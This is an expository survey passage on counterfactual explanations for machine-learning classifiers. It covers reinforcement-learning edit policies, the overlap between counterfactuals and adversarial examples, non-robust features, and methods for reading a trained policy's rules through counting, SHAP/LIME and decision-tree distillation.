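One of their models answered questions about a passage. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly answered that he spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the search shortened the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

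People could not do the same. Their score fell from 81 out of 100 with the full questions to 32 with the shortened ones on questions about passages, and from 76 to 41 on questions about pictures. When Feng and colleagues showed people a shortened question beside one of the same length made by deleting words at random, people chose each about half the time.

The same behaviour can make a search for flips miss words that matter to a person. In another example, the question was where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The search removed "Broncos" first, and the model's answer didn't change, although the passage also described where the other team practised. The model's confidence fell sharply only at the last step, when the search removed "Where". A policy rewarded for flips would get no reward for deleting "Broncos" alone, even though a person couldn't answer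 the question without it.

Feng and colleagues partly fixed this by training the model further to be uncertain about shortened questions, without changing the search. The search then shortened the Tesla question to "spend Astor money on?", and people's score on shortened questions about passages rose from 32 to 52. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. Whether a search finds readable text can therefore depend on how the model being explained was trained.

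### Unreadable prompts that work

*RLPrompt* (2022) describes a policy that writes prompts, the instructions given to a language model. The policy chooses one word at a time. It receives a reward only after it completes the prompt, and the reward depends on how well the language model does the task with that prompt. The policy needs no gradients from the language model.

*RLPrompt* used reinforcement learning to search for prompts that improve a language model's performance. The prompts it found were often ungrammatical, but they worked, even when given to other language models. This search is similar to a search for counterfactual explanations, except that it changes the instructions and aims for better performance instead of a different output. *RLPrompt* shows that such a search can produce unnatural text when the reward depends only on the model's performance.

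The transfer between models makes it less likely that these prompts exploit a quirk of one network. Feng and colleagues found something similar when they gave 150 shortened inputs to a second model with a different design, which produced the same output as the first model 81% of the time. Both results suggest that models share patterns of behavior that people don't notice.

The models in these three studies date from 2016 to 2022 and were much less capable than current ones. The studies show that searches can find meaningless text that works, but not how often this would happen with a 2026 model.

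### Training a language model to edit

A language model can rewrite a sentence instead of leaving a gap in it, and it already produces mostly grammatical text. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) use one as the edit policy in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, to revise online debate arguments that were insulting, closed to other views or hard to follow.

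The system is meant to help people write by suggesting edits that an author can accept or reject, not to explain a model. But part of its reward comes from a classifier that judges whether the revised argument is appropriate, so the policy learns to flip that classifier's output. Its edits could therefore serve as candidate counterfactuals for explaining the classifier.

They train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. PPO normally relies on a critic, but GRPO has none. For each input, the policy makes several attempts, eight in this case, and training compares them with one another. In the version that Ziegenbein and colleagues use, the *advantage* of attempt i is its reward minus the average of the group:

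Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8

Suppose the eight rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.4, so the last attempt has an advantage of 0.5 and the first has −0.2. Training makes the last attempt more likely and the first less likely. A small penalty also discourages the policy from moving too far from the original language model.

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that input. With a reward of 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, a policy that flips the output in 1% of attempts would fail all eight times on 92% of inputs, compared with less than 2% at a flip rate of 40%. The untrained Llama model already flipped 40% of the test arguments, which is a far better start than the random actions in earlier sections.

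Even so, training was expensive. The policy made 568,592 attempts, which took 72 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

### Rewards for fluency and human-likeness

Ziegenbein and colleagues give each edit three tests:

- **Similarity.** A network converts the sentence before and after the edit into vectors, which should be close if the meanings are close. The threshold is set so that about 99% of human edits would pass.
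- **Fluency.** A classifier checks that the edit doesn't make the grammar worse.
- **Conformity.** A small model checks whether the pattern of kept, deleted, added and replaced words resembles the pattern in human edits. It receives only the type of each change, without the words.

The human edits came from revisions to Wikipedia, scientific papers and news articles. An edit counts as human-like if it passes all three tests. The reward for a set of edits is

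R = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · H

H is the share of edits that are human-like. The program applies only those edits, and A is the classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how appropriate the resulting argument is. If no edits are human-like, A is 0.

This reward can encourage trivial edits. If the policy makes four edits, three of them pass, and the appropriateness score is 0.6, the reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675. If the policy only corrects one capital letter, the edit passes, and the score is 0.3, the reward is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which is almost as high.

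Ziegenbein and colleagues tested the system on 225 inappropriate arguments, and trained other versions with some of the tests left out:

| Rewards used in training | Arguments flipped | Edits passing similarity | Edits passing fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Llama) | 40.4% | 82.3% | 65.9% |
| Appropriateness only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 48.9% |
| Appropriateness and conformity | 90.2% | 72.9% | 44.6% |
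| Appropriateness and similarity | 77.3% | 95.1% | 36.6% |
| Appropriateness and fluency | 78.7% | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Appropriateness, similarity and fluency | 43.1% | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| All four | 42.2% | 91.5% | 75.7% |

Adding either similarity or fluency to the appropriateness reward reduced the flip rate by 11 to 13 percentage points, but adding both reduced it by 47. The policy could still flip the output with ungrammatical text when only similarity was tested, or with grammatical text that meant something else when only fluency was tested. With both tests, neither shortcut worked, and the policy flipped hardly more arguments than the untrained model. Adding the conformity test barely reduced the flip rate, probably because it constrains the content of an edit so little.

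The high flip rates therefore relied heavily on edits that failed at least one test. When Ziegenbein and colleagues applied only the human-like edits, every version of Llama flipped between 30% and 37% of arguments. The flip rate for the version trained on appropriateness alone fell from 90% to 32%. OpenAI's GPT-5, which received the same instructions but no extra training, flipped slightly more than any of them, at 40%.

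### Repeated editing and what people preferred

Running the fully trained policy repeatedly on its own output flipped more arguments. After 11 rounds it had flipped 66% of them, or 63% using only the human-like edits. But a similarity score between the original and final arguments fell from 0.74 after the first round to 0.50, and the share of edits that passed the fluency test fell from 76% to 45%. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the changes added up over the rounds.

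In one study, three native English speakers ranked revisions of 100 arguments by overall quality. They put the version after 11 rounds first in 82% of cases, well ahead of the version after one round. This is a good result for a writing aid, but asking people which edit they like best can be a poor way to judge explanations. The preferred version was much farther from the original than the one-round version, which made it harder to tell which changes had flipped the classifier's output.

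In another study, the speakers rated 200 individual edits on a five-point scale. The trained policy scored 4.46 for human-likeness and the untrained Llama model scored 4.42. Only the difference in fluency was statistically significant, and agreement between raters was fairly low. Training on human-likeness clearly changed the results of the automatic tests but barely affected the speakers' ratings.

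Most of the edits make sense without the others, which would be useful in an explanation. Ziegenbein and colleagues wanted writers to be able to accept or reject each suggestion separately. The policy makes about eight suggestions per argument, and someone studying the classifier could undo each one in turn to see which ones the flip depended on. This would take about eight more queries. If the changes were scattered and relied on one another, undoing one could leave a broken sentence.

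### Learning from pairs of edits

GRPO generates and scores new edits throughout training. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead collects and scores the edits first, then trains on the results. It uses *self-generated* counterfactuals, in which a language model edits a text to change its own classification of it.

They wanted to reduce a tradeoff that Mayne and colleagues reported in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). Language models' counterfactuals for their own outputs tend to be valid or minimal, but not both. A model that can't predict where its output will change can make a large edit to be safe, or a small one that probably won't change the output.

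MACRO has the model write several edits of each text. It scores each edit on whether the output flips, how far the model's preference between the old and new classes moves, and how few characters change. It then pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring edits, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the better edit more likely relative to the worse one. If an edit is an exact copy of the original text, MACRO uses it as the worse edit, so the model learns not to leave the text unchanged. MACRO leaves texts with no successful flip out of the training data, so the model learns nothing from the hardest cases.

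Wang and colleagues tested MACRO on topic classification with four language models and seven languages. Compared with asking the model to find and replace important words, MACRO raised validity by an average of 12.55% in relative terms and similarity by 3.13%, but many edits still failed. With the smaller Gemma model, average validity rose from 62% to 68% on one dataset and from 53% to 60% on the other.

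Using one model to both edit and classify also causes a problem, because training it to edit changes how it classifies. The new edits therefore explain the trained version. Explaining the original would require keeping a copy of it and testing the edits on that copy.

### Trying again without training

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, which trains no policy. A language model edits the text, and a separate classifier, the model being explained, evaluates the result. If the classifier doesn't predict the desired class, the language model gets feedback and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

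On average across the experiments, iFlip raised validity by 79% relative to three other methods that use language models, while similarity fell by 5%. Two of the three make only one attempt, so much of the gain may come from iFlip making more attempts.

A test with different kinds of feedback supports this. The language model here was OLMo2-7B, and the tasks were judging film reviews, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither:

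| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Editing the premise | Editing the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Randomly chosen words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Important words, according to SHAP | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| The classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Written comments from the language model | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

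Giving the language model the words that mattered most to the classifier worked about as well as giving it random words, and worse when it was editing premises. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model often rewrites whole sentences instead of focusing on the words it is given. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the language model identified what the classifier was responding to.

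Stopping at the first success was important. In one example from a test where Wang and colleagues turned off early stopping, the premise describes a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground, and the hypothesis has a man making designs in the dirt outside. The classifier labelled the pair "neutral", and the desired output was "contradiction". In round 2, the language model changed the hypothesis to a man carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors, and the output changed to "contradiction". In round 3, the language model added a second man making designs outside, and the output went back to "neutral". By round 4, the hypothesis included the words "in total contradiction to the original scene", but the output was still "neutral".

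When the search edited premises using the classifier's confidence as feedback, turning off early stopping cut validity from 66% to 34%.

The edit from round 2 is valid and easy to read, but it changes the activity, the object and the place at once, so a reader can't tell whether "indoors" alone would have been enough. In another example, the printed text stays the same from round to round while the output alternates between neutral and contradiction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to instability near the classifier's boundary. But a deterministic classifier would give the same output each time if the text was identical, so the difference must come from something the example doesn't show. Repeating a query is an easy way to check a flip before trying to interpret it.

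### Is a fluent edit easier to interpret?

If a fluent edit flips the output, broken grammar can't be the reason, because the sentence is grammatical both before and after the edit. Broken grammar might, however, explain the flips caused by deleting words from hotel reviews.

Fluency also makes it easier for a reader to see what changed. But a program can measure fluency without querying the explained model, so a high score isn't evidence that the reader has understood why the output flipped. In one argument that Ziegenbein and colleagues print, an older editing system replaced the one-word reply "yes!" with a full sentence about children's lack of exercise and unhealthy diets. The new sentence is readable, but it doesn't show what about "yes!" might have led the classifier to rate it unfavorably.

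A readable edit can also fail to change the classifier's label. To move a technology story into the sports category, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with iFlip changed the headline "IBM Claims Computing Crown" to "IBM Claims Tennis Crown" and made the rest of the story about a tennis giant with the world's fastest serve. The classifier still labelled it as science and technology.

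Human ratings can miss this difference between reading an edit and understanding the model. Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate edits to ten news stories from 1 to 6. iFlip scored 5.1 for completeness, compared with 3.3 and 2.8 for two other methods. But the raters were told to judge whether the edited story contained enough information to support its new category, which mostly tests the story rather than the reader's understanding of the classifier. A business story rewritten entirely as a sports story would score well, but the reader wouldn't learn which words the classifier used. The edits to news stories were fairly extensive, with an average similarity to the original of about 0.5, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for film reviews.

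Rewarding fluency may even hide what the model depends on. If a classifier responds to spelling mistakes or stray punctuation, the most informative edit might add a mistake, and a fluency reward would discourage that edit. The strange behaviour that Feng and colleagues found would have been hard to discover with a search limited to fluent sentences.

Suppose a classifier labels a comment as rude whenever it contains a word in capitals. A language model changes "You are WRONG and your plan is stupid" to "I disagree, and I think your plan has problems". The output flips, and a reader will probably conclude that the classifier responds to insults. Changing only "WRONG" to "wrong" would also flip the output and leave the insult in place. Both edits are fluent, so a fluency reward doesn't favor the second one, but a penalty on the size of the edit does.

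## When is an edit that flips the output an explanation rather than an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, mentions a 3-D printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle. People often can't see the changes, and those they can see usually look meaningless. An edit policy could easily produce edits like this, because its reward doesn't rule them out.

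### The same optimisation problem

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search for an adversarial example and the search for a counterfactual explanation as one problem:

min over x′:  d(x, x′),  subject to f(x′) = y′

Here y′ is an output other than the original. An attacker who wants a classifier to label a picture of a building "car" has to solve this problem, and so does a bank that wants to tell an applicant what would have got her the loan. Wachter and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty but had the same goal, and they called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

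The invented lender shows how close the two can be. DeepFool, a well-known attack, moves an input along the model's gradient. For a linear model, the move is

(missing score ÷ squared length of the gradient) × gradient

The lender awards two points per £1,000 of income and one per £1,000 of savings, so its gradient is (2, 1), with a squared length of 5. The applicant is 10 points short, so DeepFool would change her application by (10 ÷ 5) × (2, 1) = (4, 2), which means £4,000 more income and £2,000 more savings. The attack's edit is the closest counterfactual under straight-line distance, and it reads as ordinary financial advice.

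Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove a similar result for methods that edit latent codes. They compare C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactual explanations, with an attack called NAE (natural adversarial example). Write E for the encoder, G for the decoder and z′ for the edited code:

- NAE: min ‖z′ − E(x)‖, subject to f(G(z′)) ≠ f(x)
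- C-CHVAE: min ‖δ‖, subject to f(G(E(x) + δ)) ≠ f(x)

Setting z′ = E(x) + δ turns one problem into the other. The proof assumes that both methods use the same two networks and that C-CHVAE doesn't hold any features fixed. Even when the problems are equivalent, the methods can return different edits because both search by random sampling.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods' edits on the Adult and COMPAS data. For each person, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the features rank in the same order by how much each of two edits changes them, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between C-CHVAE and NAE edits averaged between 0.90 and 1.00. Correlations between Wachter and colleagues' method and two gradient-based attacks were 0.92 to 0.97 on Adult and on a neural network trained on COMPAS. When one method used latent codes and the other followed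 gradients, the correlations were between 0.63 and 0.86. The similarity of the edits therefore depended more on whether the methods used latent codes than on whether they were designed to explain the model or attack it.

To keep the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues used straight-line distance throughout and allowed every feature to change. This made the methods more alike than they would normally be, because Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance and in practice people would forbid some of the edits.

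### Do the features have to mean something?

Wachter and colleagues thought their explanations differed from attacks in two ways. Attackers used distance measures that favour tiny changes to many features, and the altered images didn't represent anything that could really occur.

Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Su and colleagues had shown that changing a single pixel could make a network misclassify most images. That edit is as sparse as possible and visible to people, but it doesn't help them understand the classification. Other researchers had printed altered images and photographed them with poor cameras, and the images still fooled the classifier, so adversarial images can occur in the world.

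Browne and Swift distinguish explanations from adversarial examples by whether the features mean something to the person receiving the explanation. A loan applicant knows what income is, but nobody can make sense of a building classification that depends on the redness of one pixel, because what people recognise as a building is spread over many pixels. The mathematics is the same in both cases. If Browne and Swift are right, a better search algorithm or distance measure can't turn a pixel edit into an explanation.

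Freiesleben disagrees, because meaningful features can also be used in attacks. He imagines a loan applicant who gets accepted by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is a meaningful feature, but this edit tricks the model. He also points to image counterfactuals that seem meaningful even though the methods that generate them don't use higher-level concepts.

### Do adversarial examples have to be misclassified?

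Freiesleben's own criterion is the true label of the edited input. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly. A classifier that never makes a mistake therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A search could still find the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 9, but the edited image would really be a 9.

This works well for handwritten digits, because people can look at the edited image and agree on its label. It is harder to apply to loans. Browne and Swift point out that when an institution uses a model to make a decision, there may be no independent correct answer to check the decision against. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels can be expensive to obtain or unknown.

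A correct label doesn't make an edit readable either. Suppose a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, and invisible noise changes its output to "cat". The new output is correct, so the edited image isn't an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition, but nobody can learn anything from looking at it. His definition of a counterfactual explanation would exclude this case because it requires a presentation that people can understand. But that requirement makes human understanding part of the definition, which is close to Browne and Swift's position.

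Freiesleben also says that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purposes. Suppose an applicant's closest counterfactual changes only her salary, and a slightly more distant edit also changes her gender. If the model ignores gender, the second edit wrongly suggests that gender matters.

This standard is hard for a trained policy to meet, because it usually can't guarantee the closest edit. Most policy edits would strictly count as what Freiesleben calls "alternatives", which are inputs that get a different output. He accepts that these can still be useful explanations.

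### Models can learn from features that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found that many unreadable edits use real patterns in the data, though such edits have so far looked like mistakes by the model.

They call a feature *useful* if it is correlated with the correct label. A useful feature is *non-robust* if an attacker can remove or reverse this correlation with small changes to the inputs. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a feature φ, this means

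average of y · φ(x) > 0, but average of [min over small δ of y · φ(x + δ)] ≤ 0

To test whether models can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then labeled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labeled "dog". They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled images.

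One version assigned the new classes at random, so the visible content had almost no connection with the labels. Another used a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat a dog, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would give wrong answers on the test.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
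| Altered images, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

After training on images whose labels looked wrong to people, the new classifiers did much better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. Goh showed that some visible information can leak into the labels in the random version, but this can't explain the result under the fixed rule, where visible information points to the wrong class.

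The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular trained model.

### A readable edit can be the misleading one

If a model uses features that people can't see, an edit that people can't interpret may still describe the model accurately. Suppose a classifier scores images for how much they resemble a dog. It adds one point per unit of visible shape, measured from 0 to 10, and ten points per unit of a faint texture, measured from 0 to 1. It outputs "dog" when the total reaches 10 points. A picture of a cat with a shape score of 3 and a texture score of 0.2 gets 5 points.

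| Edit | What a person sees | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Texture up 0.5 | No change | 10 |
| Shape up 5 | A much more dog-like animal | 10 |
| Shape up 2 and texture up 0.3 | A slightly more dog-like animal | 10 |

The texture edit would look like an attack, but it correctly shows that the classifier depends on texture. The shape edit is readable and also correct, although it doesn't show the dependence on texture. The combined edit is the most misleading, because a viewer would think the new shape had flipped the output, when the change in shape alone would have brought the score to only 7.

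Networks that generate realistic images could easily produce edits that combine dog-like textures and shapes, since the two occur together in real photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are tied to visible ones in this way, which may make them easier to interpret than they look. Other non-robust features respond to dataset artefacts unconnected to anything visible.

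Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features. This seems right for complete explanations but too strong for partial ones. The shape edit is a partial explanation that is both meaningful and faithful. It misleads viewers only if they assume the classifier uses nothing else.

### Edits with no real case behind them

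Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, identify a different problem, which also affects tables with readable columns. A model has to give an output even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, so decision-tree ensembles can contain small regions where the output flips although no real example of that class lies inside. An edit that lands in such a region passes verification by effect, but only because of how the model happened to extrapolate there.

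Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the model's output changing along the way. To look for unjustified ones, they sampled many points around an input, kept those with the flipped output, and linked points that were close together. They then widened the search to see whether each linked group connected to a real example.

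In a dataset of American defendants, 81% of the people tested had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. On average, these made up 27% of the flipped points around a person. In Boston housing data, 63% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby with a random forest and 29% with a support vector classifier, which draws smoother boundaries.

They also tested three counterfactual methods on the riskiest inputs, where at least a quarter of the nearby flipped points were unjustified. On the housing and defendant data, between 84% and 100% of the methods' edits were still justified. On two simpler datasets, the share fell as low as 63%. The pockets were common, but the methods' edits usually fell outside them, even though none of the methods checked for a connection to real data.

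The check needs the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. It may also miss adversarial examples, because Laugel and colleagues say their ongoing experiments suggested that these count as justified too. An unjustified edit still correctly shows what the model does. A doctor shouldn't rely on an explanation that is not supported by data from real patients, but an auditor looking for faults in the model would want to know about the pocket.

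### What does it cost to make edits readable?

One response is to allow only plausible edits, as Karimi and colleagues do in their definition of the problem. This constraint can rule out many of Laugel and colleagues' pockets, but it doesn't separate explanations from attacks, because NAE, an attack, uses the same kind of constraint as C-CHVAE, an explanation method.

The realism constraint may also supply the meaning that people find in the edits. One of Ilyas and colleagues' classifiers, trained on randomly relabelled images, had little reason to learn what a dog looks like to people. Suppose a search restricted to realistic images has to turn a cat into an image this classifier labels "dog". The search would probably produce a recognisable dog, because realistic dogs also carry the faint patterns that the classifier learned. A viewer who saw new ears and a longer muzzle would reasonably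 but wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on those features. The same could happen with any autoencoder that keeps edits realistic.

Another response is to change the model through *robust training*, which trains it on the worst small change to each input so that it can't rely on features that such changes reverse. People have to choose which changes count as small. Ilyas and colleagues note that the gradients of robust models tend to look more meaningful to people. In the simple mathematical model they analyse, robust training makes a classifier less sensitive to some directions in the data that help it classify. This can reduce accuracy, although they also describe a case where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

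Robust training has a more basic problem for somebody who needs to explain an existing model, because the edits explain the retrained model and the bank may have used the old one to refuse the applicant. An outside auditor can't retrain the bank's model.

Edits could also be limited to concepts that people already have. Browne and Swift imagine an explanation in which the image would have been labelled "car" if the unit in the network that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active. This would be readable and would describe something in the model, but it requires access to the model's internals and units with clear meanings. They cite Olah and colleagues, who found one unit that responded to many kinds of sports ball and another that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Some units had no identifiable meaning.

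If people write the list of concepts, every edit has a name, as with chemists' lists of substitutions. But if the model depends on a feature outside the list, the search will either fail or find a larger edit that happens to change that feature too.

An auditor can get some idea of what a constraint hides by searching with and without it. In the invented dog classifier, an unconstrained search would find an invisible edit that flips the output, while a search limited to shape would find only a very visible one. The shape edit may still be the better one to show people, but the auditor would know that it leaves out something important, the classifier's sensitivity to invisible changes.

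### What does a policy add to the problem?

A search that starts over for each input exploits a weakness in the model only if it finds one near that input. An edit policy trains on many inputs and is rewarded for any flip, so it can learn to exploit the same weakness repeatedly.

Suppose a quirk in the training data leads a lender's model to accept anyone with seven pets. The reward for an edit is 1 if it flips the decision, minus a penalty for its distance from the original application. Raising income or savings has an average penalty of 0.15, but the increase needed differs between applicants. Changing the number of pets to seven has an average penalty of 0.20 and always flips the decision.

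| Policy | Share of outputs flipped | Average penalty | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the right change to income or savings | 100% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Gets that change wrong for one applicant in ten | 90% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Always changes pets to seven | 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A policy that hasn't fully learned the financial edits therefore does better by giving every applicant seven pets. This edit is also easier to learn, because it requires little information about the applicant. A separate search that had already found a smaller change to income would gain nothing by switching to pets.

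Attackers look for similar shortcuts. Freiesleben cites work on universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a classifier on many images. The unreadable prompts that *RLPrompt* found are related because each prompt was used on many inputs.

A policy can repeat the same edit without exploiting a quirk of the classifier. CFRL's repeated increases in capital gain, for example, could reflect a strong pattern in the census data. Validity and distance can't show which explanation is correct.

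One test is to run the policy's edits through a second model, trained separately on the same kind of data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models when both have learned similar non-robust features. They trained five types of network on the images relabelled by a fixed rule. The types that learned most from these images were also the ones the original model's adversarial examples fooled most often. If the seven-pets edit flips only the first lender's model, it probably exploits a blind spot of the kind *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes. If it flips both, the cause is more likely to be a pattern in the data. Transfer doesn't show that people can understand the pattern, and an edit that fails to transfer still correctly describes the first model's behaviour.

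Repetition can also help the auditor. One applicant with seven pets might look like a strange but harmless result, but a thousand of them would be hard to miss. The auditor can tell what was changed because "pets" is a named column. If a policy added the same faint texture to a thousand images, an auditor could find it by averaging the differences between the edited images and the originals, but still not know what the texture was.

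## Can people read the rule the edit policy has learned?

If a thousand edits all set the number of pets to seven, an auditor can describe the whole policy in one sentence. Most policies make different changes for different people, so a description has to give both the change and the inputs that lead to it, as in "Raise income if savings are below £20,000, and otherwise raise savings." Unlike a list of edits, this rule covers applicants the auditor has never looked at, and a single applicant who doesn't fit would prove it wrong.

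In *RELACE*, the first version of the ReLAX paper, Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2021) wanted to make the search itself transparent by extracting rules like this from the policy. Each of the simpler ways to read a policy gives only part of the rule.

### Counting the edits

The simplest way to read the rule is to run the policy on many inputs and count what it changes. Chen and colleagues did this in a later version of their paper, using national data on COVID-19. They collected 17 features of 156 countries and trained XGBoost to predict whether a country's risk of death from the disease was high or normal. The model classified 85% of the test countries correctly. They then ran ReLAX on the 16 high-risk countries in the test set, and it changed an average of 1.67 features per country.

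The main edits were a lower death rate, lower unemployment, more nurses, a smaller urban share of the population and less obesity. Chen and colleagues call these recommendations sensible, even obvious. They also say the recommendations' accuracy is "confirmed" because many countries adopted similar strategies. For nurses, they cite the United States, which approved visas for more than 5,000 nurses from abroad. For obesity, they cite American figures on hospitalisation and severe illness among COVID-19 patients aged 18 and under.

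This is weak support, partly because Chen and colleagues let the policy change only features that a country could act on, and only in a direction they considered plausible. It could never raise unemployment, for instance. A search that picked at random from the permitted changes would also have produced sensible-looking advice. The match with real measures would be informative only if the policy matched them better than random choices did, and the paper doesn't make that comparison.

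Queries can establish that XGBoost's output flips when the number of nurses goes up, but not whether more nurses would save lives. The American visa decision suggests that officials thought more nurses would help, but they would presumably have thought so even if XGBoost had ignored nurses completely. The decision doesn't show that the measure worked either, since that would require comparing deaths in countries that hired more nurses with deaths in similar countries that didn't.

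Some of the five changes are hard to use as advice. A lower death rate is close to the result a country wants, and Chen and colleagues interpret it as a broad suggestion to improve people's quality of life. This resembles the advice to have less credit-card debt, which Shavit and Moses called correct but useless. Chen and colleagues also suggest that lower unemployment and a lower urban share of the population might make people more aware of the pandemic and more careful, but none of the edits involves awareness. High-risk countries in the data may have been more urban for other reasons, such as how well they recorded deaths.

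The count is a useful but incomplete description of the policy. A reader learns which kinds of change were common among the roughly 27 made across the 16 countries, but not what conditions in a country led the policy to add nurses there and reduce obesity somewhere else.

### Which inputs does the policy respond to?

Saleem and colleagues looked at the conditions instead, by applying SHAP and LIME to their policy. They ran the policy on the test set, recorded every state it passed through, and averaged each input's influence scores over a random sample of those states.

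They were mainly interested in the predicted class, whose rank varied between the two methods:

| Rank of the predicted class | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 datasets | 4 datasets |
| Second or third | 2 datasets | 1 dataset |
| Outside the top five | None | 2 datasets |

Saleem and colleagues describe the overlap between the methods as partial. Both methods rank the predicted class first only on Adult and German Credit. This is the smallest overlap possible, because one method ranks it first on five of the seven datasets and the other on four. Every dataset therefore has at least one method that ranks it first, so SHAP ranked it first on both datasets where LIME left it out of the top five. On those two datasets, a reader using LIME would draw the opposite conclusion about the policy from a reader using SHAP.

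Part of the trouble may be that both methods alter some inputs while leaving others alone. The explained model computes the predicted class entirely from the other features, so a state that combines a refused applicant's income and savings with the class "accepted" can't occur, and the policy never trains on one. Its response to such a state is therefore poor evidence of how it treats real applicants. Retraining the policy without the class is a better test of whether the class matters, and doing so lowered validity on every dataset.

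Even a reliable ranking would be easy to misread, because it covers what the policy uses to choose an action, which can be quite different from what the policy changes or what the lender uses. Suppose a policy for the invented lender raises income whenever the applicant is refused and lowers it whenever she is accepted, and half of the sampled states are refusals. The policy raises income with probability 1 for refusals and 0 for acceptances, so the average is 0.5. SHAP would attribute the whole difference from that average to the predicted class, giving it a score of magnitude 0.5 and income a score of 0. Yet every edit changes income, and the lender gives income twice the weight of savings.

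A feature can also rank as important even if the policy never edits it. Saleem and colleagues leave unchangeable features in the policy's input because those features may help it choose an edit. Age, for example, could rank near the top if the policy raised income for younger applicants and savings for older ones.

The averages also give more weight to people who need long edits. An edit that takes 30 steps adds about 30 states to the pool that Saleem and colleagues sampled from, while a one-step edit adds one or two. The ranking could therefore mostly reflect how the policy handles difficult cases.

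### Fitting a decision tree to the policy

A decision tree can show both the condition and the change. It tests a series of conditions, such as whether savings are below £20,000, and each final branch, or leaf, specifies an action. *Policy distillation* means fitting a readable model like this to imitate a trained policy. The basic method is to run the policy on many inputs, record each state and the action the policy took there, and fit a tree that predicts the action from the state.

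The tree will make some mistakes, and a mistake may lead it to a state that the policy would never have reached. The recorded data then contain no example for that state. Earlier distillation methods handle this with DAgger. They run the tree, look up what the policy would have done in each state the tree reached, add those actions to the data and fit the tree again. They also use the policy's estimates of future reward, which can show where a wrong action would reduce that reward most.

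Chen and colleagues point out that these methods weren't designed for policies like ReLAX's, whose actions combine a feature with an amount. The amount is hard to put into a short rule. Suppose ten applicants end up in the same leaf and need raises of £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £10,000, and the policy gives each of them exactly enough. If the rule in that leaf is the average raise of £5,500, only five of the ten get the loan. A raise of £10,000 would work for all ten but is nearly twice the average change the policy made. A formula for the amount would be more accurate but harder to read.

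*RELACE* extends distillation to this kind of policy, extracting its rules as a decision tree, and tests the method on diabetes data. The policy flipped 90% of outputs and changed 1.86 features on average, and the tree's validity was within 5% of the policy's. The later journal version, *Explain the Explainer* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2024), also extracts the rules as a decision tree and uses them to explain the policy in two real-world cases.

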